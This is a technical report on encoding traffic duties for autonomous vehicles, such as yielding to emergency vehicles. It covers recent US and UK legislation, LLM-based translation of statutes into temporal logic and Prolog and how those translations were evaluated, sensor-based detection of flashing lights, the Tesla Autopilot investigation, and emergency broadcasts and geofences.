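A band is also of little use during the drive, because the car reaches the fire truck in ten seconds, and the Austin school-bus case shows that a person who answers a car's query in real time can get it wrong. The planner should follow the strict version, and whoever reviews the recording can use the band. However, the strict version of one duty may conflict with the duty not to impede traffic.

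### Numbers and standards in recent legislation

Lawmakers can supply the missing numbers themselves, as California did for one situation in Senate Bill 1246. The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. A company will face a fine of up to $10,000 per vehicle if its car blocks ambulances, fire trucks or police for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by San Francisco's transportation authority, adds that other violations carry fines of up to $5,000.

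The 30 minutes start with a recorded request, so anyone can check when they have passed. But "blocks" is still an open-textured word. If a fire engine squeezes past the car, or the crew runs its hose around it, a court will have to decide whether the car "blocks" them. Half an hour is also a long time at a fire, and the limit covers how quickly a company clears up after a failure, without giving the car any guidance on how to stay out of the way.

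The legislature was less willing to fix other numbers. An earlier version of the bill required a technician at the scene within 10 minutes. A California Legislature analysis describes an amendment that replaced this with immediate dispatch and arrival within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. In the enacted version, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must dispatch technicians immediately, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must adopt guidelines on "reasonable response times" by July 1, 2028. This replaces the numerical limit with an open-textured term and leaves the DMV to quantify it.

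The Reason Foundation opposed the bill's exactness in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, objecting to "rigid mandates" and arguing that the bill contradicted rules the DMV had spent months developing with public comment.

The DMV meanwhile took much more drastic action under a standard with no number in it. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) after they had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The open wording let the agency act without having listed that failure in advance, as exact limits would have required, but it gave developers little warning of where the limit lay.

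After incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas adopted rules requiring licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions two other failures, in which one Waymo car tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction in March and another drove into floodwater in April. An official can easily check that a company has filed a plan, but must use judgement to decide whether the plan is good. Even a good plan does not prove that the car will follow it.

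Britain has kept a general standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the test that British courts already use for careless and dangerous driving. It sets the benchmark above the average driver, and so avoids the main weakness of thresholds based on how people commonly drive. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must also be able to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, but the Act gives no figure for "acceptably low".

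In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. The Act's standard applies to a system's overall safety, so a car could meet it and still pass every fire truck too fast, provided it drove well enough elsewhere. To detect this, a regulator would have to examine those encounters separately and decide what a careful and competent driver would have done in each.

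## Translating a whole traffic code with language models

Researchers wrote the German motorway formulas and the Queensland overtaking rules by hand, a few provisions at a time. A full traffic code has many more provisions. An earlier project reviewed 207 numbered sections of Virginia's driving law and found 114 that apply to automated vehicles. When work began on *NeuroSTAR*, the 2026 system for translating statutes into LTLf, researchers had formalized only six of these by hand.

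Part of the problem is that coding law by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day, with a serious risk of burnout. The other 108 Virginia sections average 273 words, which makes about 60 pages at 500 words a page, or twelve to fifteen days of work. That is manageable for one state, but fifty states with similar amounts of text would take one person two and a half to three years, and legislatures would keep amending the text in the meantime.

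Hiring more people creates another problem, because coders disagree. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders formalized the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked independently, about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common list of terms, 26% to 53% matched. An expert's formula is therefore one interpretation among several, so it is a poor standard for grading a machine's output.

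### Three kinds of output

A language model can draft a formula in seconds, so most of the remaining work is checking it. Three systems from 2026 differ in what they produce and in how their developers evaluated it. *NeuroSTAR* produces temporal-logic formulas. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline from Tongji University in Shanghai that lists, in words, what a car must and must not do in a given scene. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces rules in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules.

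| System | Source text | Output | How people judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroSTAR* | 108 sections of Virginia law | LTLf formulas | Raters examined one trace that each formula rejects | 89 of 106 passed |
| Jian and colleagues | 310 provisions of Chinese law | Required and forbidden behaviour, in words | Word overlap with requirements written by hand | 0.733 (required) and 0.772 (forbidden) out of 1 |
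| Zin and colleagues | 20 rules from German court decisions | Prolog rules | Experts read the code | 15 of 20 correct |

These results do not form a ranking. Only in the Prolog study did people judge each complete translation, and those rules were single sentences.

### Finding the drives on which formulas disagree

*NeuroSTAR* uses a fixed library of 352 atomic propositions, which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated from the driving laws and the six hand-written formulas. Two other language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, then translate each section using this library. Each runs at a low and a high setting for randomness, which makes four generators. If a formula contains a grammatical error or a proposition from outside the library, the generator has to repair it.

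Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, so comparing their text would not help much. *NeuroSTAR* therefore converts each one into an automaton, as Esterle and colleagues did to build their monitor. Standard operations on automata then produce traces that one formula accepts and another rejects. Suppose two generators translate the duty to stop for an ambulance as

G( *a* → *s* )  and  G( *a* → F *s* )

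where *a* means that an ambulance is approaching and *s* that the car has stopped at the edge of the road. If the ambulance approaches from second 0 and the car stops at second 4, the drive violates the first formula and satisfies the second. Language models acting as judges compare this trace with the statute and vote on whether the drive is lawful. If they vote yes, the first generator receives the trace as one that its formula should accept.

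The two formulas also disagree about a drive in which the car stops only after the ambulance has gone. The judges should vote no on this drive, and the second generator then receives the trace as one its formula should exclude. Each generator also receives all the candidate formulas, without their authors' names, before it writes a new version. The loop ends when all the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most central of those is close in meaning to another.

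The method relies on the assumption that judging one concrete drive is easier than writing a correct formula. This is plausible, and the researchers found the same when they tried to compare long statutes with formulas themselves. However, the judges only see drives on which the candidates disagree. If every generator makes the same mistake, no such drive exists and the loop stops with the wrong formula. The researchers accept this risk because they found that the models agreed on a right answer much more often than on a wrong one. But they can measure this only where they know the right answer, and they don't know it for these Virginia sections.

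### What the Virginia results measure

Statutes proved much harder to translate than the sentences researchers usually test on. The generators' first candidates all had the same meaning for 86.7% of the instructions in a benchmark of 98 robot instructions averaging nine words, but for only 25.0% of the Virginia sections (27 of 108). After several rounds of feedback, the formulas converged for 107 sections. One of these formulas was trivially true, so no drive could violate it.

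For each of the other 106 formulas, the researchers generated a shortest possible trace that the formula rejects. Two researchers judged whether the drive in that trace really broke the law, and a third settled disagreements. The majority said that it did in 89 cases (83.9%). The other 17 formulas had also converged, so agreement among the generators did not guarantee that a formula would pass even this test.

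It is unclear how much of the result is due to the loop. On the robot instructions, *NeuroSTAR* produced a correct formula in 87.8% of cases, against 86.2% for the same language models with an ordinary prompt. On a benchmark of synthetic sentences, it did slightly worse, at 75.8% against 76.5%. After the researchers removed ambiguous sentences, it did better on both, by about three percentage points. They report no comparison with ordinary prompting for Virginia, where the generators disagreed most and the loop could have helped most.

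### Testing the ambulance formula

*NeuroSTAR*'s developers present its formula for § 46.2-829, the duty to yield to an approaching emergency vehicle, as an example of its strengths. In the full version, *ego* is the car under test and *v1* is the other vehicle:

```
G( (φ₁ ∧ ¬officer_directing_traffic)
     → F( φ₂ ∧ ( (φ₂ U φ₃) ∨ G φ₂ ) ) )

φ₁ = v1_is_emergency ∧ v1_emergency_lights
     ∧ v1_emergency_siren ∧ v1_approaching
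φ₂ = ego_stopped ∧ ¬ego_at_junc
     ∧ (ego_on_shoulder ∨ ego_in_rightmost_lane)
φ₃ = ¬φ₁ ∨ officer_directing_traffic
```

The formula has no deadline, so it accepts a car that ignores the ambulance and parks on the shoulder much later. The table traces such a drive, with no officer present:

| Moment | Ambulance approaches | Ambulance is close behind | Ambulance has passed | Car drives on | Car parks |
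|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ (trigger) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ₂ (required conduct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| φ₃ (release) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trigger holds only at the first two moments. For each, the part after F becomes true when the car parks, because φ₂ and φ₃ both hold then.

A car can also satisfy φ₂ without parking, by stopping in the rightmost lane. Waiting in that lane at a red light ten minutes later is enough. On a road with one lane in each direction, the car's only lane is also the rightmost one, so a car that stops directly in front of the ambulance satisfies the formula, although the statute requires the driver to go to the nearest edge of the roadway.

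The formula's trigger is also narrower than the law's because it mentions only the siren. An ambulance sounding its air horn with its lights flashing triggers the duty under the Code of Virginia's *Right-of-Way* article but not under the formula.

The formula can be made stricter without adding a clock. If φ₁ U ( φ₁ ∧ … ) replaces F( … ), the car must stop while the ambulance is still approaching, and the drive in the table violates the formula. But a driver who is boxed in by traffic and cannot reach the edge before the ambulance passes also violates it. The statute allows for this, since it requires the driver to pull over "as quickly as traffic and other highway conditions permit". *NeuroSTAR* describes F as encoding that phrase. F allows the driver time, but it drops the requirement to be quick.

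### Why one rejected trace cannot reveal a weak formula

The raters saw only a drive that the formula rejects, so they could detect a formula that was too strict (it rejects lawful drives) but not one that was only too weak (it accepts unlawful drives). Every drive that a formula of the second kind rejects is unlawful, so the formula passes. For example, a formula for § 46.2-829 that rejected only cars ramming the ambulance would have passed.

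The shortest trace the actual formula rejects is a single moment in which the ambulance is approaching, no officer is present and the car has not stopped. If a rater treats that moment as a complete drive, the driver never pulled over, and the rater could fairly call it a violation. The trace does not show how the formula treats a car that stops too late.

*NeuroSTAR* states that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that checking all the drives a formula accepts and rejects would have been impractical. The test therefore does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the system captures the "necessary temporal semantics" of 83.9% of the sections. Some of the 17 failures may not be errors either, because the raters were told to call a drive a violation only if they were sure.

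The researchers suggest also showing raters accepted traces. These would need to be chosen carefully, because the shortest trace that the ambulance formula accepts can be a single moment with no ambulance in it. Such a trace complies only vacuously, so a rater would learn nothing from it. A useful accepted trace must contain the trigger, and ideally a car that has not done what the duty requires by the time the trigger ends. The drive in the table is an example, and a program could find it by searching the formula's automaton.

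### Missing words and too many words

The dominant limitation in the Virginia study was vocabulary. Even with 352 propositions, the library often lacked the ones that a section needed. Section 46.2-868.1 defines aggressive driving through several kinds of conduct, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. *NeuroSTAR* reduced it to

G ¬*ego_aggressive_driving*

This formula is correct in a sense, but a monitor can't use it until someone defines the proposition, which was the original task. The formula would also do well in the raters' test, because the shortest trace it rejects is one moment of aggressive driving, which clearly breaks a law against aggressive driving.

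The formulas also left out numbers and places, because the library often had no propositions for distances in feet, speeds in miles per hour, named routes or listed counties. A section may therefore lose the parts that its drafters had made precise.

If the language model invents propositions as needed, it may give the same fact different names in different clauses. Horner and colleagues tried this with an Australian telecommunications code, for which experts had used the proposition *resolvable15Days* throughout. Most models used variants such as *resolveIn15Days* and *resolvedBy15Days* in different clauses, and a reasoning program treats these as unrelated facts. Giving the models a list of earlier names made them reuse names more often, but frequently in the wrong place.

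The models also mishandled cross-references. One clause allowed a company to close a complaint if it had complied with certain other clauses. The models created a proposition for this compliance but did not use it when they formalized those other clauses, so nothing could make it true and the permission never applied. The Virginia code has many cross-references, such as the one in Section 46.2-829 to another section's definition of an emergency vehicle. *NeuroSTAR* handles them by adding the text of the other section to the prompt.

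### Matching laws to scenes

Jian and colleagues describe traffic scenes with a taxonomy instead of formulas. The taxonomy is a tree of 227 nodes that covers roads, infrastructure, temporary traffic management, the environment, objects and digital messages. Each node provides a tag, such as "T-intersection". The researchers split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each by hand with the tags of the scenes it applies to.

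They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to assign the tags itself. The model answers yes or no to whether a provision describes a scene with a given tag. Training keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts only a 20-token piece of artificial prompt for each tag.

Without this training, the model assigned far too many tags. It found 95.6% of the correct tags (its recall), but only 19.3% of the tags it assigned were correct (its precision). It often gave the intersection tag to provisions that merely mention traffic lights. Training raised precision to 76.3% and left recall almost unchanged at 95.3%. The trained model's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative, which looked up passages in an official guide to scene categories.

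To find the law for a scene, the pipeline retrieves every provision whose tags are all present in that scene, which serves as a simple test of whether a conditional duty is triggered. One wrong extra tag on a provision can prevent it from being retrieved where it applies, so the remaining precision errors could cause missed duties if the pipeline relies on predicted tags. Exceptions are also difficult because adding a fact to a scene can bring in more provisions but never remove one. If an officer waves the car through, the pipeline still retrieves the original duty, and the language model must find the exception in the text.

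The model then turns the retrieved provisions into required and forbidden behaviour. The researchers tested this on 896 combinations of tags, drawn from 5,897 recorded Chinese scenarios, and compared the output with requirements they had written by hand. Word overlap was 0.733 for required behaviour and 0.772 for forbidden behaviour, about twice the best alternatives' scores of 0.364 and 0.390.

Word overlap is a lenient measure for this purpose. "Pull over and stop until the ambulance has passed" and "pull over and stop after the ambulance has passed" share eight of their nine words and so score 0.89, but a driver following the second would stop too late. The researchers also measured overlap in pairs of adjacent words, which is more sensitive to word order. The pipeline scored 0.592 on this measure for required behaviour, while the two ambulance sentences would score 0.75.

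The pipeline has a more convincing use in maps. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of roads in nine robotaxi regions in the United States and China. A map can record facts that a camera cannot see, such as whether a road built like a motorway lies inside a town. In the Bavarian case, that fact determined whether the German corridor duty applied. However, a map cannot record events that aren't known in advance, such as where a fire truck will stop.

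They also ran the pipeline as a monitor at a national competition in China, where 20 driving systems drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic and pedestrians on crossings. The study gives no separate figure for emergency vehicles. Seventeen of the 20 systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings, but the study does not report how often the monitor missed violations. The organizers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the figures do not measure how often these systems would break the law in ordinary traffic.

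### Translating court decisions into Prolog

The rules that Zin and colleagues translated come from German court decisions about the solid white line. Each rule gives a court's interpretation of the marking in one sentence, for example that a driver must not cross the line to turn left into a driveway. The text of a statute leaves out this kind of legal knowledge.

Their prompt takes the language model through four stages:

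1. Identify who is acting, what the action is, the conditions, any exception, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits the action.
2. Describe the scene, including facts the rule takes for granted, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
3. Write the rule using Prolog predicates, preferably from a list of 60.
4. Set out the rule, the scene, the code and a short explanation in a fixed format.

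The second stage is the most distinctive. A rule against overtaking in the oncoming lane where there is a solid line omits that the two lanes are adjacent and that the line lies between them, but the program needs both facts.

Experts judged 15 of the 20 translations from the four-stage method correct. A plain prompt with 19 worked examples produced 12 correct translations, and the same prompt with the rules rewritten in simplified, more logical English produced 11. The four stages corrected four of the plain prompt's errors and introduced one new error, a difference too small to rule out chance. All the translations came from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

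Some of the errors would matter on the road. The plain prompt translated a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* left as one for traffic going straight ahead *and* left. None of the methods could represent the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line.

A better language model would still be limited by the target language. Prolog as used here has no operators for time, so the model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into prohibitions with no end. The duty to remain stopped until an ambulance has passed would also become endless. The translations also did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules prevails. One of the 20 rules forbids crossing the line and another permits it in exceptional cases, so a program containing both must specify which takes priority.

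### Checking a formula against its source

TR2MTL (2024), an earlier system by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, prompts a language model to translate a traffic rule step by step into MTL, which can express deadlines. It leaves people to check the translations. This is sensible for a few dozen rules, but for a whole code it brings back much of the work that automation was supposed to save.

Wan and others proposed a partly automatic check in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (2024), using equivalence verification. Two formulas are equivalent if no situation satisfies one and violates the other, and software can often determine this conclusively. The statute itself is not a formula, so the comparison needs a second formula from another source, and *NeuroSTAR* uses other generators to produce it.

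In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a language model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English version without seeing the original rule. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the language model looks for the step that went wrong and repairs only that step.

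They applied the method to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, including rules on school buses and emergency vehicles. They used first-order logic, which has no built-in operators for time. As an independent check, another model compared each original rule with its English reconstruction. Across their experiments on traffic and wildlife law, it found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning among rules that failed the equivalence test as among those that passed. The test therefore helps identify which translations to distrust.

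Amrollahi and colleagues stress that passing does not prove a formula correct. For example, the ambulance formula would probably translate into English as "the driver must eventually pull over and stop", and formalizing that sentence would produce F again. The two formulas would agree even though both had lost the statute's urgency. A person could notice the missing words by comparing the English version with the statute, without reading any logic.

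*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the second formula from the grammar of the sentence. A rule-based parser produces the readings that the grammar allows, and the program certifies a language model's formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. If an exhaustive search finds no match, the program reports that the formula is not derivable. If the search is inconclusive, it abstains. Errors in the language model's interpretation therefore do not affect the check. However, the operative sentence of § 46.2-829 is about 90 words long, and such sentences are very hard for any parser to analyze.

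A grammatical check also resolves less than a court does. When Virginia's school-bus law lacked the word "at", a driver was acquitted on the literal reading. That reading was grammatical, so it could have passed such a check.

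## Detecting that a duty has switched on

The move-over formula is evaluated with its trigger *e* already given as true or false, where *e* means that a stationary vehicle with flashing lights is at the roadside, ahead or level. On the road, software has to infer whether *e* is true from sensor readings while the car travels 30 m every second, and an error in *e* can produce a wrong verdict.

### From sensors to a proposition

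No single sensor establishes all four parts of the proposition: that there is a vehicle, that it is standing still, that its lights are flashing, and that it is at the roadside ahead.

The camera is the only common sensor that can detect the lights. At 300 m, in an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers a 50-degree view, a truck 2.5 m wide spans only about 12 pixels and each lamp one or two. An object detector, usually a neural network, draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. It also has to compare successive frames to tell whether a light is flashing, and to rule out turn signals and reflections of the sun.

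Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, works in the dark and, over several scans, shows whether the truck is moving. But it does not normally show whether the lamps are on, and few pulses return from a truck 300 m away. Microphones can pick up the siren of an approaching ambulance but are little help with a parked truck, whose crew has usually switched the siren off. A map adds the position of the shoulder, so the software can tell a truck parked beside the road from one blocking the lane.

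If each of the four judgements is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 92% of the time.

### Scene graphs

Researchers often combine these results in a scene graph, which represents a traffic scene as objects (the nodes) linked by relations (the edges). For the example, a small graph would be:

```
car         in         right_lane
truck       on         right_shoulder
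truck       ahead_of   car              (300 m)
left_lane   left_of    right_lane

car:    speed = 30 m/s
truck:  class = fire_truck, speed = 0 m/s, lights = flashing
```

The software builds a new graph for each frame, and *e* is true if the graph contains a vehicle on the shoulder, ahead of the car or level with it, with a speed near zero and flashing lights. Evaluating *e* on each graph in sequence produces the trace that a temporal formula needs.

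In *Abstract Scene Graphs*, Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) also write such questions as graphs. One of their examples describes a car that starts braking once it is within 20 m of a static obstacle, with the condition "velocity = 0" attached to the obstacle. A program searches the current scene for the same arrangement of objects and then checks the conditions.

Two of Saxena and colleagues' simplifications would cause trouble at a fire scene. A measured speed is rarely exactly zero, so the condition needs a tolerance. The program also assumes that at most one part of the scene fits the pattern, but a police car parked behind the fire truck would make two. They add that the search is too demanding for general use in a moving car and that they need a faster method.

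A graph is only useful for questions about properties it records. If it has no entry for lamps, nobody can define *e* from it. Missing propositions caused the same problem in automatic translation.

### How accurate the graphs are

Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, measured how well scene graphs support temporal formulas. They built graphs from 850 recorded drives of 15 seconds each and used LTLf formulas to find particular situations. These are the F1 scores for two of them, where a match had to cover at least half the event and identify the right vehicle:

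| Information in the graph | Following a car within 30 m | Another car cutting in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.238 | 0.327 |
| Video, positions and speeds | 0.423 | 0.813 |
| Video, positions, speeds and map | 0.607 | 0.855 |

With video alone, only about one in six reported cases of car-following was correct, partly because the software that built the graphs assumed that every road has three lanes and that the car is always in the middle one. The software also estimated distances from a fixed camera angle, so a bump in the road shifted all the estimates. Its distance category "visible" covers 30 to 60 m. If a graph recorded the fire truck only once it was within 60 m, a car at 30 m/s would have two seconds' notice.

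The higher scores probably overstate what a car could achieve while driving. Ramdhan and colleagues took positions and speeds from the data set's annotations and derived the correct answers for these two situations from the same annotations and maps. The remaining errors came largely from tracking, which means recognizing the same object from one frame to the next. The car-following score rose from 0.607 to 0.802 when the scoring no longer required the right vehicle. Confusing the fire truck with a parked van beside it would matter for the move-over duty, because only the fire truck has flashing lights.

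### When the lights hide the truck

Flashing lights meant to make a vehicle conspicuous can make it harder for a camera system to detect. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights. The lights were off for 15 seconds, then on for 15. They then ran four widely used object detectors on every frame.

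With the lights off, the detectors recognized the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, three detectors' scores fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. In one pair of images, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. As the lights flash, their glare changes the brightness of the whole car in the image. The effect appeared with cameras from seven driver-assistance products and was mainly a problem in the dark.

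Existing methods for removing glare made the pictures look better but didn't improve detection much, and they were too slow for driving. The group's method combines glare removal with a detector retrained on images of emergency lights. It raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33 on two detectors, running at 30 to 50 frames per second.

Feldman and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors because they had no access to the ones in Tesla's cars. Their results show that the weakness is common in this kind of software, but not that any particular car has it. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights in certain circumstances.

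Intermittent detection also causes a logical problem, because the move-over formula treats ¬*e* as the release. Suppose the detector loses the truck for a single sample at second 6, and the car holds 30 m/s throughout:

| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck really ahead or level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *e* as detected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
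| *l* (car in left lane) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The car moves left, returns to pass the truck in the right lane at full speed, and then moves left again. This drive violates the formula with the true values but satisfies it with the detected values, because the duty appears to end at second 6 and the new duty that starts at second 8 allows another five seconds.

An engineer can prevent this by ending the duty only after the truck has been out of sight for, say, two seconds. The car then stays left for an extra 60 m, which does little harm. The delay does not help if the detector never finds the truck.

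### The Tesla investigation

Well before driverless taxis became common, Teslas using Autopilot had struck stationary first-responder vehicles in or beside the road in a series of crashes. NHTSA opened an investigation in response on August 13, 2021 (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it at all times.

The inquiry grew to cover 956 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla hit something in its path in 211 of them, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. This group includes the emergency-scene crashes, but the agency did not count them separately. Feldman and colleagues report 16 documented cases.

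For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash. The driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. The driver in the fire-truck example has ten. In one of the crashes reviewed, in March 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

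NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. That explains why the drivers failed to step in, but not why the system had not reacted to the vehicles. Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023. The following April, NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall and opened a recall query to find out whether the remedy was effective. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, by January 28, 2026, but this figure does not show whether the update works.

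A separate investigation of FSD, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, concerns poor visibility in general rather than emergency lights. NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation in March because of crashes in which FSD failed to notice in time that common road conditions were impairing its cameras. In those crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

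Even a good detector raises many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose a car drives through 100,000 road segments, 100 of which contain a trigger. Its detector finds 95% of the triggers (its recall) and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other segments.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No trigger | about 100 | about 99,800 | 99,900 |
| Total | about 195 | about 99,805 | 100,000 |

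About half of the 195 alarms are false, although the detector is wrong in only about one segment in a thousand. In general, if *p* is the share of segments with a trigger, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp* / ( *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) )

Rarer triggers make this much worse. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers 20 million tenth-of-a-mile segments. If 200 of them contain a trigger, the same detector finds 190 and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

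Ramdhan and colleagues ran into this problem with school buses. None of their 850 drives contained a bus with its stop sign extended, so they added seven dashcam videos that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial AI model, was given the frames and detected all seven buses, but it also reported an extended stop sign in seven of the 850 drives. The false-alarm rate was only 0.8%, yet half of the 14 alarms were false. Without the added videos, every alarm would have been false. The perfect recall is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen videos in which a person could clearly see the sign.

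The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. A car that misses a fire truck passes firefighters at 30 m/s. A needless lane change usually does little harm, but a needless stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. If a missed duty is *M* times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real trigger exceeds 1/(1 + *M*). If missing the truck is 20 times as bad as a needless lane change, the car should change lanes at any probability above about 5%. If a needless stop is as bad as a missed duty, the car should stop only above 50%.

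The car can also wait for better evidence, because the truck looks larger in the image as the distance shrinks. A four-second lane change covers 120 m at 30 m/s, so in the example the car can observe for at most six seconds before it starts to change lanes. Easing off the accelerator in the meantime does almost no harm if the alarm proves false.

A false trigger makes a monitor report a violation of a duty that never applied, while a missed trigger makes the drive look compliant because the formula is vacuously true. A monitor that uses the car's own detector misses the same trucks as the car, so an independent check needs another source for the trigger. Suppose the car detects 95 of the 100 trucks that trigger the duty and moves over only for those. Its own records will show perfect compliance, even though it failed to move over for five trucks.

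### Broadcasting the trigger

The emergency vehicle could supply that source by announcing itself. In October 2025 the Federal Highway Administration, FHWA, published the results of a trial in which a stopped emergency vehicle sent a radio message to approaching cars. The message contained the position of the incident, the desired reduction in speed and the desired safety margin. Software in a test car received it and controlled the car accordingly. Evaluators from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center applied four criteria:

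| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The emergency vehicle broadcasts its location and the length of road affected | Met |
| The car leaves the lane next to the emergency vehicle and slows down | Met |
| After the incident, the car returns to its lane and to the normal speed limit | Met |
| The car follows the normal and reduced speed limits correctly and smoothly | Met for the limits, but the evaluators recommended smoother acceleration and braking |

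Darkness and glare don't affect a broadcast as they do a camera, and it can reach a car before the truck is in view. It states the length of road covered, which sets where the duty ends. It also gives a specific speed, whereas Virginia's statute requires only a "safe speed". The crew's preferred speed is not automatically the legal one, but the crew knows where the firefighters are standing.

The trial tested only one use case, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliable it would be on ordinary roads. The agency wants to test more complicated incidents, run more simulations and reduce software bugs. It also wants to develop standardized messages with industry and emergency services. Without them, a fire truck from one county might be unable to alert every make of car.

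### Emergency geofences in California

Under section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, dispatchers, police officers and other emergency responders can issue an *emergency geofencing message*, sent to the company instead of the car, that directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. California enacted the law in 2024, and it took effect on July 1, 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles adopted matching rules that April.

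California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives a manufacturer two minutes from receiving the message to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area. The deadline applies to the instruction, not the cars' departure. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), adds that cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. If cars violate the restriction, the company may lose its permit or have it limited.

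Two minutes is far too long for the move-over duty. A car at 30 m/s covers 3.6 km in that time and would have passed the fire truck before anyone at the company had read the message. Geofences suit a building fire or a flooded street, where the danger lasts long enough to redirect a fleet. They also need preparation, since a manufacturer has up to 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the information needed to start after an official gives notice that they want to use the system.

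The definitions in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allow the message to identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means. An address is easy for a dispatcher to give, but it does not show how far the hoses extend. If the official does not specify the boundary, someone at the company has to choose it.

The drafters also had to decide when the duty ends. In the department's first version, an avoidance area stayed in force until the agency that requested it cleared it. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, in a comment prepared with the city's police and fire departments, objected that this burdened dispatchers and contradicted the statute, under which the official sets a duration and the order lapses unless someone extends it (SFMTA, 2025). The department agreed and changed the rule (California DMV, *Final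 Statement of Reasons*).

If an official forgot to act, the draft would have kept cars away from an empty street. The same lapse under the final rule may let cars return while firefighters are still working. The company has then followed the order, and the car has to recognize the scene itself. But under the final rule, a program can calculate exactly when the duty ends from the start time, duration and any extensions.

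### When no message comes

The move-over duty applies whether or not a stopped emergency vehicle sends a message, and most will not send one for the foreseeable future. In California, a manufacturer must certify under Article 3.8 that its system is designed to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances. The only stated exception is for departures needed to enhance safety. A company therefore cannot excuse failing to detect a stopped fire truck by saying that no one sent a geofence.

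Police cite manufacturers by issuing a notice of noncompliance, which California's *Vehicle Code section 38752* allows only an officer who observes the violation to issue. A fire crew fighting a fire is unlikely to write down number plates for the police. With a system like Autopilot, the human driver remains responsible for supervising the car.

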